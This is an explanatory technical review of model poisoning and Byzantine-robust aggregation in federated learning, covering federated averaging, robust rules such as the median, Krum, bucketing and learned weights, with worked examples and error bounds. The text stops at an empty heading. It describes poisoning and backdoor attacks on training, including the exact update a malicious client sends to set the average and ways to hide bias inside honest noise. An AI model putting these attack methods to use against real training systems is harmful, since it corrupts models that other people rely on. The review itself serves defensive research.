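# Model poisoning and non-stationary client updates in federated learning

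## Federated averaging, malicious clients and updates that change over time

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not share. Each participant, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters. A central server combines these changes into a new shared model and sends that out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. What people type, for example, would make excellent training data but includes their passwords. By 2019, Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, and others had proposed it for drug discovery, reinsurance and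 medical imaging, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

Because clients keep their data private, the server can't check their updates against the data that supposedly produced them. A few clients that send false updates can pull the shared model away from what the honest clients would have produced. These clients are harder to catch because honest updates also change from round to round.

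### One training round

The server repeats five steps. It picks a sample of the available clients; a phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends the selected clients the current model and a training program, and each client trains on its own data. The server then collects the replies, often dropping slow clients once enough others have replied, and updates the shared model.

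The training on the client is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The client splits its data into small batches, and for each batch $b$ it takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $w$ is the vector of model parameters, $\ell(w;b)$ is the loss (the average error on the batch), $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data, the client subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. That difference is its update. The server then applies federated averaging:

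$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} p_{i,t}\, u_{i,t}, \qquad u_{i,t} = w_{i,t} - w_t, \qquad p_{i,t} = \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{j \in S_t} |D_j|}$$

In this formula, $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, and $S_t$ is the set of clients selected from all $n$ for that round. Client $i$ holds the dataset $D_i$, with $|D_i|$ examples, and has the model $w_{i,t}$ after local training. Its update is $u_{i,t}$ and its weight in the average is $p_{i,t}$. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates for one parameter are +2, +1 and −1. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the parameter moves by 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1.

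McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of whole models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. They also tested when averaging neural networks works. When they trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points and averaged the parameters, the resulting model performed badly. When both models began from the same starting point, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. The broadcast at the start of each round gives clients that common starting point.

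Federated averaging also greatly reduces communication. On a next-word prediction task built from the posts of more than 500,000 authors, McMahan and colleagues reached their target accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 when clients sent a single gradient per round. The gain shrank when clients' data differed sharply. With the same training settings, a digit recogniser needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when every client had a random mix of digits, and 229 when most clients had only two digits each. Even without an attacker, clients with different data send updates that *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes as pointing in "legitimately different directions".

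Federated averaging is still the standard, although it has no protection against false updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 platforms from industry and academia. All of them offer federated averaging, but only three list a robust aggregation rule, meaning one whose error stays bounded when a limited fraction of the updates is arbitrary.

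### Phones and institutions

The clients may be devices or organisations, and the two cases differ so much that a result about one may have little bearing on the other. In the cross-device setting, Avent and colleagues put the population at between a million and ten billion devices, of which the server selects 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and 5% or more of the selected devices fail or drop out in each round. The server generally keeps no identifiers, and a given device will probably take part only once. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations. They are almost always online, the server can identify each one, and most take part in every round.

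One corrupted phone among millions hardly matters, but one corrupted hospital among ten has a tenth of the weight in every round, if they all hold equal amounts of data, and can watch how the model responds. A server can also build a record of a hospital's behaviour, but not of a phone that never takes part again. Any defence that scores clients on their past therefore needs something close to the cross-silo setting, or at least a pool small enough for clients to come back. The digit experiments of McMahan and colleagues mostly used 100 clients with ten selected per round, which matches neither the phone case nor the hospital case very well.

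### What an attacker can do and know

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything. The name comes from an allegory about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors, but a Byzantine client need not be malicious. In *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) count software bugs and communication errors among the causes. They also include clients whose data legitimately differ from everyone else's, even though these clients follow the protocol. The malicious fraction, δ, is the share of Byzantine clients among all $n$ clients, so with 100 clients and δ = 0.1, ten are Byzantine.

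An attacker who controls a client can corrupt the model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the client's training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and then lets training run as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update itself. Altered data reach the server only through the client's update, so a defence that holds against arbitrary updates also holds against data poisoning. It is less clear whether poisoned data could produce every poisoned update. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal result. They added that an attacker might be able to use data poisoning on many more clients than model poisoning, which could make up for the weaker method.

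Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy or stops it from converging. A targeted attack, or backdoor, makes the model misclassify chosen inputs while leaving its other predictions alone. In one example from Avent and colleagues, a small visual mark on pictures of green cars causes the model to label them as birds. The distinction is not sharp, because an attack on a feature that occurs in every test image is in effect untargeted. Still, defences against one kind often fail against the other, since a backdoor update can closely resemble an honest one and overall accuracy barely changes. What follows is mostly about untargeted attacks, and how far a fraction δ of the clients can distort the combined result.

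A client needs the current model to train, so an attacker who controls a selected client has $w_t$, along with that client's data and the update it would honestly have sent. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) say an attacker has partial knowledge if they have only the models and data of the malicious clients, and full knowledge if they also have the models of all honest clients and know the server's aggregation rule. Dou and colleagues tested their own defence against an attacker with full knowledge, because that is the worst case.

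Chen and colleagues consider that case impractical because the attacker must wait for the honest updates before using them, and a client that waits for the slowest of the others may miss the deadline. This is a fair objection to attacks that need exact copies, but Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe how a client can estimate the others' combined contribution without waiting. The difference between two successive shared models is the last round's combined update. A client that took part can subtract its own contribution, leaving everyone else's. Late in training, successive rounds are similar, so the result is a good estimate of what the others will contribute this round. A hospital will have the two successive models this requires, but a phone usually won't.

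An attacker may compromise real clients or register fake ones. These clients may coordinate within a round or pass information to clients selected later, and the attack may be fixed in advance or adapt during training. How many clients an attacker could realistically control is an empirical question. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also lists the server and outsiders on the network as possible adversaries. Research on model poisoning usually assumes the server is honest, on the grounds that its operator has nothing to gain from a spoiled model.

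### Four reasons why updates change

McMahan and colleagues ran their experiments with a fixed set of clients, each with a fixed dataset. They noted that in a deployed system users would also add and delete data, clients' availability would depend on who their users are, and some clients would send corrupted updates, but they left these problems for later work. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) describes practical deployments as "rarely stationary".

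An honest update depends on two things, apart from random noise in the training:

$$u_{i,t} = F(w_t, D_{i,t}) + \text{noise}$$

$F$ is the local training procedure, and $D_{i,t}$ is the data that client $i$ holds in round $t$. A Byzantine client can replace the right-hand side with anything. The server has only $w_t$ and the updates it receives. These updates can change between rounds for four reasons.

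Training is meant to change the model, so client updates change over time even if nobody's data change and nobody attacks. Updates tend to be large early on and, as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note, small and similar from round to round once the model is close to convergence. A limit on update size that suits round 10 may therefore be far too loose by round 1,000. However, only the average update must shrink, because individual updates can stay large and cancel each other out when clients' data differ. In phased estimation, what clients send also changes by design, since the server decides after each phase what they will sample next.

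An honest client's data can drift over time, for example when a keyboard's owner picks up new slang or a clinic buys a new scanner. *FedDAA* (2025) distinguishes this drift from heterogeneity. Let $P_i^t(x,y)$ be the distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ at client $i$ at time $t$. Clients $i$ and $j$ are heterogeneous if $P_i^t \neq P_j^t$, and client $i$ has drifted if $P_i^{t-1} \neq P_i^t$, so clients can differ from each other without any of them drifting. *FedTeddi* (2025) measures drift by how much a client's gradient changes between consecutive periods while the model is held fixed. A server that only collects updates cannot make this comparison directly, because the model has changed by the time the next update arrives.

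**The set of participating clients changes.** Clients join and leave, and the server draws a new sample each round. In an example from McMahan and colleagues, speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different hours, so the average update shifts with the time of day even though no individual client has changed. Sampling also changes the number of attackers in a round. If 20% of a large pool is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, about one round in nine has no malicious clients, about one in eight has four or more, and about six in a thousand have a malicious majority. *DROP* (2025) draws attention to malicious majorities, which become more likely as the sample gets smaller.

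A client may act honestly for a hundred rounds and then turn malicious. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, give evading detection as one motive, but a software update that introduces or removes a vulnerability can also change a client's behaviour without anyone planning it. The fraction of malicious clients can stay constant even as different clients become malicious.

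### Learning what is normal from the past

Many defences compare a client's current behaviour with a record of earlier rounds. FLDetector, for example, predicts each client's next update from its previous ones and flags clients that keep departing from the prediction. The version in *FedSECA* (2024) starts from the client's previous update and adds a correction based on the estimated curvature of the loss function. It then measures the distance between this prediction and the update the client sent, and uses the average distance over ten rounds as the client's score. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the clients into two groups and keeps the group with the lower scores.

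Curvature describes how a gradient changes as the model moves, so the correction deals with only the first of the four causes. When a clinic starts using a new scanner, its update will differ from the prediction, and that error will stay in the ten-round average for ten rounds. An attacker who adds the same offset to every update from the beginning is consistent with its own record, because the offset appears in both the prediction and the actual update and cancels. Dou and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, complain that existing detectors often misclassify benign clients as malicious.

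Reputation schemes have a related problem. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every client starts with a reputation of 1. After a bad round, the server multiplies each participant's reputation by a penalty below 1. After a good round, it multiplies by a number slightly above 1, up to the original maximum. The server is more likely to select clients with higher reputations. Honest clients that share a bad round with an attacker lose reputation until later good rounds restore it. This seems reasonable when attackers cause the bad rounds. But if a round goes badly because honest data have shifted, the clients with the new data lose reputation, the server selects them less often, and the model adapts more slowly to current conditions.

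Some designs do not distinguish between the causes of unusual client updates. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes a test for "client drift" that is meant to catch both deliberate attackers and honest clients whose labels are wrong or whose data have changed. An operator probably wants to catch clients with wrong labels, but may not want to catch those whose data have changed, because their new data can be the examples the model most needs.

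A long running average is also less reliable when clients switch between malicious and honest behavior. Dorfman and colleagues point out that it can still include old, corrupted values from a client that has since become honest. Aggregation rules that ignore past updates avoid this problem, but they can fail to converge even when the set of Byzantine clients never changes.

### Kinds of evidence

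A proof can cover every possible attack, but only if the clients and data satisfy its assumptions, and Avent and colleagues say that in real learning problems they often don't. Simulations show that a particular attack or defence works on a particular dataset, usually a public one that researchers have divided among simulated clients because few of them have access to millions of phones. Measurements under deployment constraints, such as random selection and uneven hardware, show how much of a simulated effect remains, although the clients are often still simulated. Benchmarks test many methods in the same way, which is the only fair way to rank them because, as Raj and colleagues found, individual papers use different datasets, data splits, attacks and metrics.

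## Theory of a single round: what an extreme update does to the aggregate

Federated averaging multiplies each update by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which lets a single client decide the outcome. Suppose $n$ clients have equal weight, client $i$ sends $x_i$, and the last client wants the mean to be some vector $T$. If it knows what the others sent, it sends

$$x_n = nT - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} x_i$$

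If client $n$ sends $nT - \sum_{i<n} x_i$, the others' updates cancel and the mean is $nT/n = T$. Unequal weights don't prevent this. With weights $\lambda_i$, the client sends $(T - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i x_i)/\lambda_n$, which works as long as $\lambda_n$ isn't zero. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues concluded in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no fixed linear combination tolerates even one Byzantine client. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but it would first have to identify the attacker.

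The rest of this section uses an example with one model parameter and ten clients. Nine clients are honest and send 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, ..., 1.08, which add up to 9, so the honest mean is 1. To make the overall mean −5, the tenth client sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59. It can also do damage without knowing the other values. If it sends 1,000, the mean becomes 100.9. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues expect the distortion from one such attack to last only a few rounds, perhaps just one, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect probably has to repeat it.

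### Rules that limit a single client

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the largest fraction of arbitrary inputs it tolerates before attackers can push its output without limit. For the mean it is zero. Statisticians have long known rules that do better, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two of them for distributed training. Both treat each coordinate $k$ of the update separately:

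$$[\mathrm{CM}]_k = \mathrm{median}\big([x_1]_k, \dots, [x_n]_k\big), \qquad [\mathrm{TM}_\beta]_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

CM is the coordinate-wise median. TM is the trimmed mean, where $U_k$ contains the values left after the server removes the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$. In the example, the median is 1.01, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 1.00 and 1.02. Trimming one value at each end removes 0.92 and 1,000, and the remaining eight also average 1.01. The attacker would have got the same results by sending 1.08, so it gains nothing by sending 1,000.

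The median has a breakdown point of one half. If eight malicious clients send 1,000 alongside the nine honest ones, the median is 1.08, which is still an honest client's value. A ninth attacker moves it to 500.54. The trimmed mean has a breakdown point of $\beta$, which the server must choose in advance. If the server trims one value at each end and two clients send 1,000, one of those values remains in the average.

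The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates:

$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - x_i \rVert$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the client updates. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) proposed it as a replacement for federated averaging in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. It tolerates corrupted updates with up to half the total weight. If all honest updates lie within a distance $r$ of some point, the geometric median lies within $\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}\,r$ of that point, where $\delta$ is the corrupted share of the total weight. The factor multiplying $r$ is 2.25 when $\delta$ is 10%, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%, so the guarantee becomes nearly useless well before $\delta$ reaches 50%.

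The geometric median has no closed formula, so the server approximates it by repeated weighted averaging, giving distant updates less weight each time. Because every step is an average, the method works with secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only sums of updates. Pillutla and colleagues estimate that it requires three times the usual communication. However, clients must follow the aggregation steps even if their updates are false, so this version does not cover fully Byzantine clients.

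Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the updates it receives. Let $f = \delta n$ be the number of Byzantine clients. Each update gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours $N_i$, and the lowest score wins:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Krum} = x_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\min_i s(i)$$

Krum ignores the farthest updates because counting them would let two attackers work together. Suppose the server instead chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and a second attacker joined the example and sent 100.9. The mean of all eleven values would then be exactly 100.9, and the mean minimises total squared distance, so the server would choose the second attacker's update. Krum compares 100.9 only with its seven nearest neighbours, which are honest values about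 100 away, so its score is far too high to be chosen.

Krum can still select a Byzantine update, but only if it lies close to honest ones. Its score must be no higher than any honest update's. Each honest update has $f+1$ others outside its neighbourhood, and at least one of these is honest and at least as far away as every neighbour. Distances between honest updates therefore bound the honest scores, which in turn limit how far the selected update can be from the honest ones.

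Krum requires $2f+2 < n$, which allows up to three Byzantine clients out of ten. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) modifies Krum slightly to work for any $f < n/2$. The original guarantee also requires honest noise to be small compared with the gradient. For ten clients with one attacker, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the gradient to be at least 4.8 times as long as the standard deviation of an honest update. Gradients shrink as training converges, so this condition will eventually fail unless clients use larger batches to reduce the noise.

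Norm clipping keeps the average but limits the length of each update to $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Clip}_\tau = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i \rVert}\right)$$

With $\tau = 2$, the server reduces 1,000 to 2 and the result is 11/10 = 1.1. No number of attackers can make the output longer than $\tau$, so clipping never breaks down in the strict sense. But five attackers who send −1,000 against the nine honest clients turn the result slightly negative, at −0.07, while the median is still 0.95. The limit is also hard to set. In the example with one attacker, $\tau = 1.1$ gives 1.01, but with $\tau = 0.5$ the server shortens every honest update and the result is 0.5. Centred clipping, a variant, measures length from an estimate of the honest average instead of from zero.

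| Rule | Breakdown point | Tenth client sends 1,000 | Tenth client sends −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 100.9 | −99.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | 1/10 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Geometric median | 1/2 | 1.00 to 1.02 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Krum with $f = 1$ | just under 1/2, if $f$ is set high enough | 0.98, 1.00 or 1.02 (a tie) | 0.98, 1.00 or 1.02 (a tie) |
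| Norm clipping at 2 | none, but the output can be anything up to length 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

### How much error remains

A breakdown point only separates finite errors from unlimited ones. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, argue that this is too weak a standard for training a model and propose a stricter one. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the honest updates and $\hat{x}$ the output of the rule. The honest updates are independent, and the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the honest spread. A rule is robust up to a fraction $\delta_{\max}$ if, for every $\delta \le \delta_{\max}$,

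$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2$$

for some constant $c$. The error must vanish if there are no attackers or if all honest clients agree. In the example, the average squared distance between two honest clients is 0.006, so $\delta\rho^2$ is 0.0006, which corresponds to an error of about 0.024. The median is off by 0.01.

Karimireddy and colleagues also state a matching lower bound: for some honest distributions, every rule has an expected squared error of at least $\delta\rho^2$. This is because the server can't tell an attacker from an unusual honest client. Suppose nine clients send 1, one sends 10, and at most one of the ten is an attacker. If the client that sent 10 is the attacker, the honest mean is 1. If that client is honest and one of the others is the attacker, the honest mean is (8 × 1 + 10)/9 = 2. The server receives the same ten numbers in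 both cases. A robust rule has to return 1 in the first case, because the honest clients agree perfectly, and that answer is off by 1 in the second.

More clients don't help. If 900 clients send 1, 100 send 10 and up to 100 may be lying, the two possible honest means are still 1 and 2. The same construction gives a general lower bound that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, both use. For any rule, the worst-case ratio of the squared error to the variance of the honest updates around their mean is at least

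$$\frac{f}{n-2f} = \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

This is 1/8 when 10% of clients are malicious, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%.

Some results achieve a smaller error than the bound allows because they rely on stronger assumptions. Karimireddy and colleagues, for example, consider honest updates that are never longer than $\rho$. A server that clips at $\rho$ leaves them all unchanged, and the attackers can move the average only by about $\delta\rho$. The squared error is then of order $\delta^2\rho^2$, roughly ten times smaller than $\delta\rho^2$ when $\delta = 0.1$. But the server has to know a strict limit on the length of every honest update, while the general definition limits their spread only in expectation.

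Yin and colleagues also obtain an error proportional to $\delta$ instead of $\sqrt{\delta}$. They assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that honest gradients are not too skewed or, for the trimmed mean, not too heavy-tailed. If each client holds $m$ examples, the best possible error for strongly convex problems (those whose loss curves upward everywhere) is of order

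$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The first term is the bias the attackers introduce, and the second is ordinary sampling error. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and $\delta = 0.1$, both terms equal 0.01. With 10,000 clients, the second falls to 0.001 but the first stays at 0.01. Only more data per client reduces the bias. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median has an extra error of order $1/m$, which is harmless if each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients, but a phone in a population of millions will not have that many.

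Errors can also accumulate across coordinates. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of honest updates in the direction where they vary most. If nothing else is known about them, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta d}$ for a model with $d$ parameters, while the best possible is $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a million parameters, the difference is a factor of 1,000. Estimators designed for high dimensions avoid this factor, but according to Karimireddy and colleagues they take on the order of $d^2$ operations per round, or about a trillion for that model.

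A bounded error can still ruin a round. Suppose the nine honest values are a hundred times as spread out, so the clients send −7, −5, −3 and so on up to 9. Their mean is still 1. If one attacker sends −1,000, the median is 0 and the model doesn't move. If two attackers do it, the median is −1 and the model moves in the wrong direction, even though nine of the eleven clients are honest and the median is far from its breakdown point. The attackers don't need extreme values, because sending −1 would have the same effect. Dorfman and colleagues note that if honest updates deviate from the true gradient by $\sigma$, attackers who stay within that noise can add a bias of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$ in every round.

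### What robust rules cost honest clients

Robust rules can also fail when nobody attacks. Suppose an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and the output of Krum must each be +1 or −1, however many clients there are. Karimireddy and colleagues call such rules "middle-seekers" because they select a typical update, and in a divided population no update is near the average.

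A lopsided distribution can cause the same problem even if it has a single peak. Another of their examples has density $p(x) = 3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$, so most values are just above 1 but a few are much larger. The mean is 1.5 and the median is $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$. The median underestimates the mean by 16% however many clients there are, and the error is in the same direction in every round.

Karimireddy and colleagues then tested the effect on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They made each digit half as common as the one before, in both training and test data. They shuffled the examples and divided them among 16 honest clients, which computed each gradient from a single example. Rules based on the median and geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits. The model had learned those two and ignored the other eight, because gradients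 from rare digits looked like outliers. The trimmed mean was not limited to 75%.

Computing each gradient from a single example is an extreme setting. With larger batches, every client's batch contains a mixture of digits, so the gradients are more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that median-type rules may be good enough for ordinary image tasks with large batches. They warn mainly about small batches, unbalanced data and language, where a few gradients are often very large.

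The rules also differ in their worst-case error. Let $\kappa$ be the largest possible ratio of a rule's squared error to the variance of the honest updates. Allouah and colleagues found that, ignoring constant factors, $\kappa$ for the trimmed mean falls towards zero as attackers become rarer. Their bounds for the median, the geometric median and Krum stay at about 1. Bareilles and colleagues confirmed this for Krum with a proof that resembles the ±1 example. If just under half of the updates are at one point and the rest are at another, Krum has to return one of the two points.

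MultiKrum, which many practitioners prefer, averages the updates with the $m$ lowest Krum scores. Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that it is robust in this sense, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already analysed a slightly modified version under a related definition. With 100 clients and one attacker, their formulas put $\kappa$ between 0.98 and 5.9 for Krum, and between 0.04 and 1.3 for MultiKrum when it averages 99 updates. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below 0.01. The ranges overlap slightly, so the bounds don't prove that MultiKrum is better in this case, but they make it likely.

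### When honest clients have different data

Heterogeneity makes all of this worse because it increases the honest spread. Let $\mu_i$ be the update client $i$ would send on average and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its sampling noise. For two honest clients,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2 + \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Larger batches reduce the first term but not the second. If one hospital treats children and another treats the elderly, their updates will differ no matter how large their batches are.

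Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested plain averaging and four robust rules on unbalanced digits with 20 clients and no attackers. When every client had a random mixture of the data, all five methods reached between 97.7% and 98.8% accuracy. When clients had different digits, averaging and centred clipping still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. In this test, those three rules were about 9 to 18 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging.

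Attackers make some error unavoidable. Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean. Allouah and colleagues showed that when clients use all their data in gradient descent, so that there is no sampling noise, a robust rule keeps the squared length of the remaining gradient to at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks toward zero with more rounds. This gradient would be zero at an optimum. No algorithm can guarantee less than order $\delta G^2$, so a rule whose $\kappa$ is proportional to $\delta$ is about as good as possible. Two methods achieve this by averaging updates before applying a robust rule.

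**Bucketing** is the remedy in the 2020 paper by Karimireddy and colleagues. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. Suppose 21 honest clients send eleven values of +1 and ten of −1. The mean is 0.05 and the median is 1. With seven buckets of three, the median of the bucket averages is always 1/3 or −1/3, because a median of +1 or −1 would need four buckets filled with that value, and fewer than twelve clients sent either one. The median's distance from the mean therefore falls from 0.95 to at most 0.38.

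Bucketing divides $\rho^2$ by $s$, but one attacker spoils a whole bucket, so the malicious share can grow from $\delta$ to $s\delta$. If four of the 21 clients are malicious, they land in four different buckets in nearly half of all shuffles, and then control a majority of the seven buckets. Without bucketing, the median would withstand ten attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore shrink the buckets as the share of attackers grows, setting $s = \lfloor \delta_{\max}/\delta \rfloor$, which gives buckets of two here. With that choice, they prove an error of order $\delta\rho^2$ for Krum if fewer than a quarter of clients are malicious, and for the geometric median if fewer than half are. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of $d$.

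The guarantee holds on average over the shuffles, and Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky shuffle can be much worse. Their own method, **nearest-neighbour mixing**, involves no chance. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, counting the update itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j}$$

Here $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest update to $x_i$. In the running example, the nine nearest neighbours of each honest value, counting itself, are the nine honest values, so each honest value becomes exactly 1.00. Averaging the value 1,000 with eight honest values gives 112. The median of the ten new values is 1.00, which is the correct answer.

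Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. Clients sent running averages of their gradients. The table shows the highest test accuracy reached in 800 training steps under whichever of five attacks did the most damage. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
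|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave the best worst case for every rule, though it wasn't the best in every comparison. Under one attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. Even the best combination was 19 points below training without attackers. The trimmed mean did surprisingly badly alone, since its worst-case guarantee was already of the best possible order.

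The theory doesn't really explain the size of these gains. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. This bound can guarantee an improvement only if $8f < n-f$, meaning fewer than one client in nine is malicious. In the experiment, almost one in four was malicious, which makes $\frac{8f}{n-f}$ about 2.5. The bound can support mixing when attackers are rare, but the case for mixing at higher fractions rests on the experiments.

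### Learning the weights

Many robust rules give equal weight to every client they keep. If the excluded clients held most of the examples of some digit, the model will then see too few of them. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, instead let the server learn the weights $p_i$ together with the model $w$:

$$\min_{w,\,p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, \ell_i(w) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i p_i = 1, \quad 0 \le p_i \le t, \quad \text{at most } k \text{ weights above zero}$$

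Here $\ell_i$ is client $i$'s loss. The cap $t$ prevents a few clients from dominating the aggregate, and the limit $k$ forces the server to exclude at least $n-k$ clients. With $k = n-f$ and $t = 1/(n-f)$, the server must drop exactly $f$ clients and weight the rest equally. A higher cap allows unequal weights.

Each round of this method, called FedLAW, has two exchanges. Clients first send their gradients $g_i$, and the server uses the old weights to build a trial model $\tilde{w} = w - \alpha \sum_i p_i g_i$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Clients then report their loss and a new gradient $\tilde{g}_i$ on the trial model. The server computes

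$$h_i = p_i + \beta \Big( \alpha\, g_i \cdot \sum_j p_j \tilde{g}_j - \ell_i(\tilde{w}) \Big)$$

where $\beta$ is the step size for the weights. It keeps the $k$ largest values, adjusts them to satisfy the constraints and updates the real model with the new weights. A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the weighted gradient of the group and if its loss is low.

The second condition has a weakness because clients report their own losses. Parsa and colleagues have a separate theorem for attackers who report false ones. An honest hospital with difficult cases may also have a high loss, and its update could get less weight as a result. The error bound includes the differences in loss between honest clients, divided by $\alpha$, but Parsa and colleagues measured these differences and found them small even with very uneven data.

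Their main theorem also assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The server has to enforce this by norm clipping, so it would shrink an attacker's update of 1,000 before applying the learned weights. The bound also grows with the number of attackers, not just their share. For 200 clients with 80 attackers, the formula guarantees a useful direction only if the average honest gradient is more than 32 times as long as the typical difference between clients' gradients. This is unlikely with heterogeneous data, so here too the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

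Parsa and colleagues ran those experiments with 200 clients, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, with moderately uneven data and 40% of clients maliciously swapping labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy. The next best method, Bulyan, which combines Krum-style selection with a coordinate-wise median, reached 62.2%. When attackers reversed their gradients and the data were more uneven, FedLAW led by 59.4% to 56.2%. Against an attack designed to blend in with honest updates, it only matched the strongest alternatives. They compared FedLAW with several versions of bucketing but not with nearest-neighbour mixing, so it's unclear whether FedLAW or nearest-neighbour mixing is better.

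The second exchange adds communication, but Parsa and colleagues found that FedLAW reached higher accuracy for the same total number of exchanges. They intend FedLAW for organisations that take part in every round.

All these methods have to infer what is normal from the clients themselves. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the server a small, vetted dataset. The server trains on it to obtain a trusted direction and turns each client's update towards that direction, more strongly if the two disagree. This loosens the usual limit on the share of malicious clients. But the server's data must resemble the clients' data, and many applications use federated learning because nobody can collect such a dataset.

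## Theory of many rounds: why small biases accumulate and how memory helps

A robust rule limits the error in each round, but training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds. Random errors mostly cancel over that time, while errors that always point the same way add up. Researchers call an attack time-coupled if it relies on this accumulation. We assume for now that the same clients are malicious in every round.

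### How a small bias adds up

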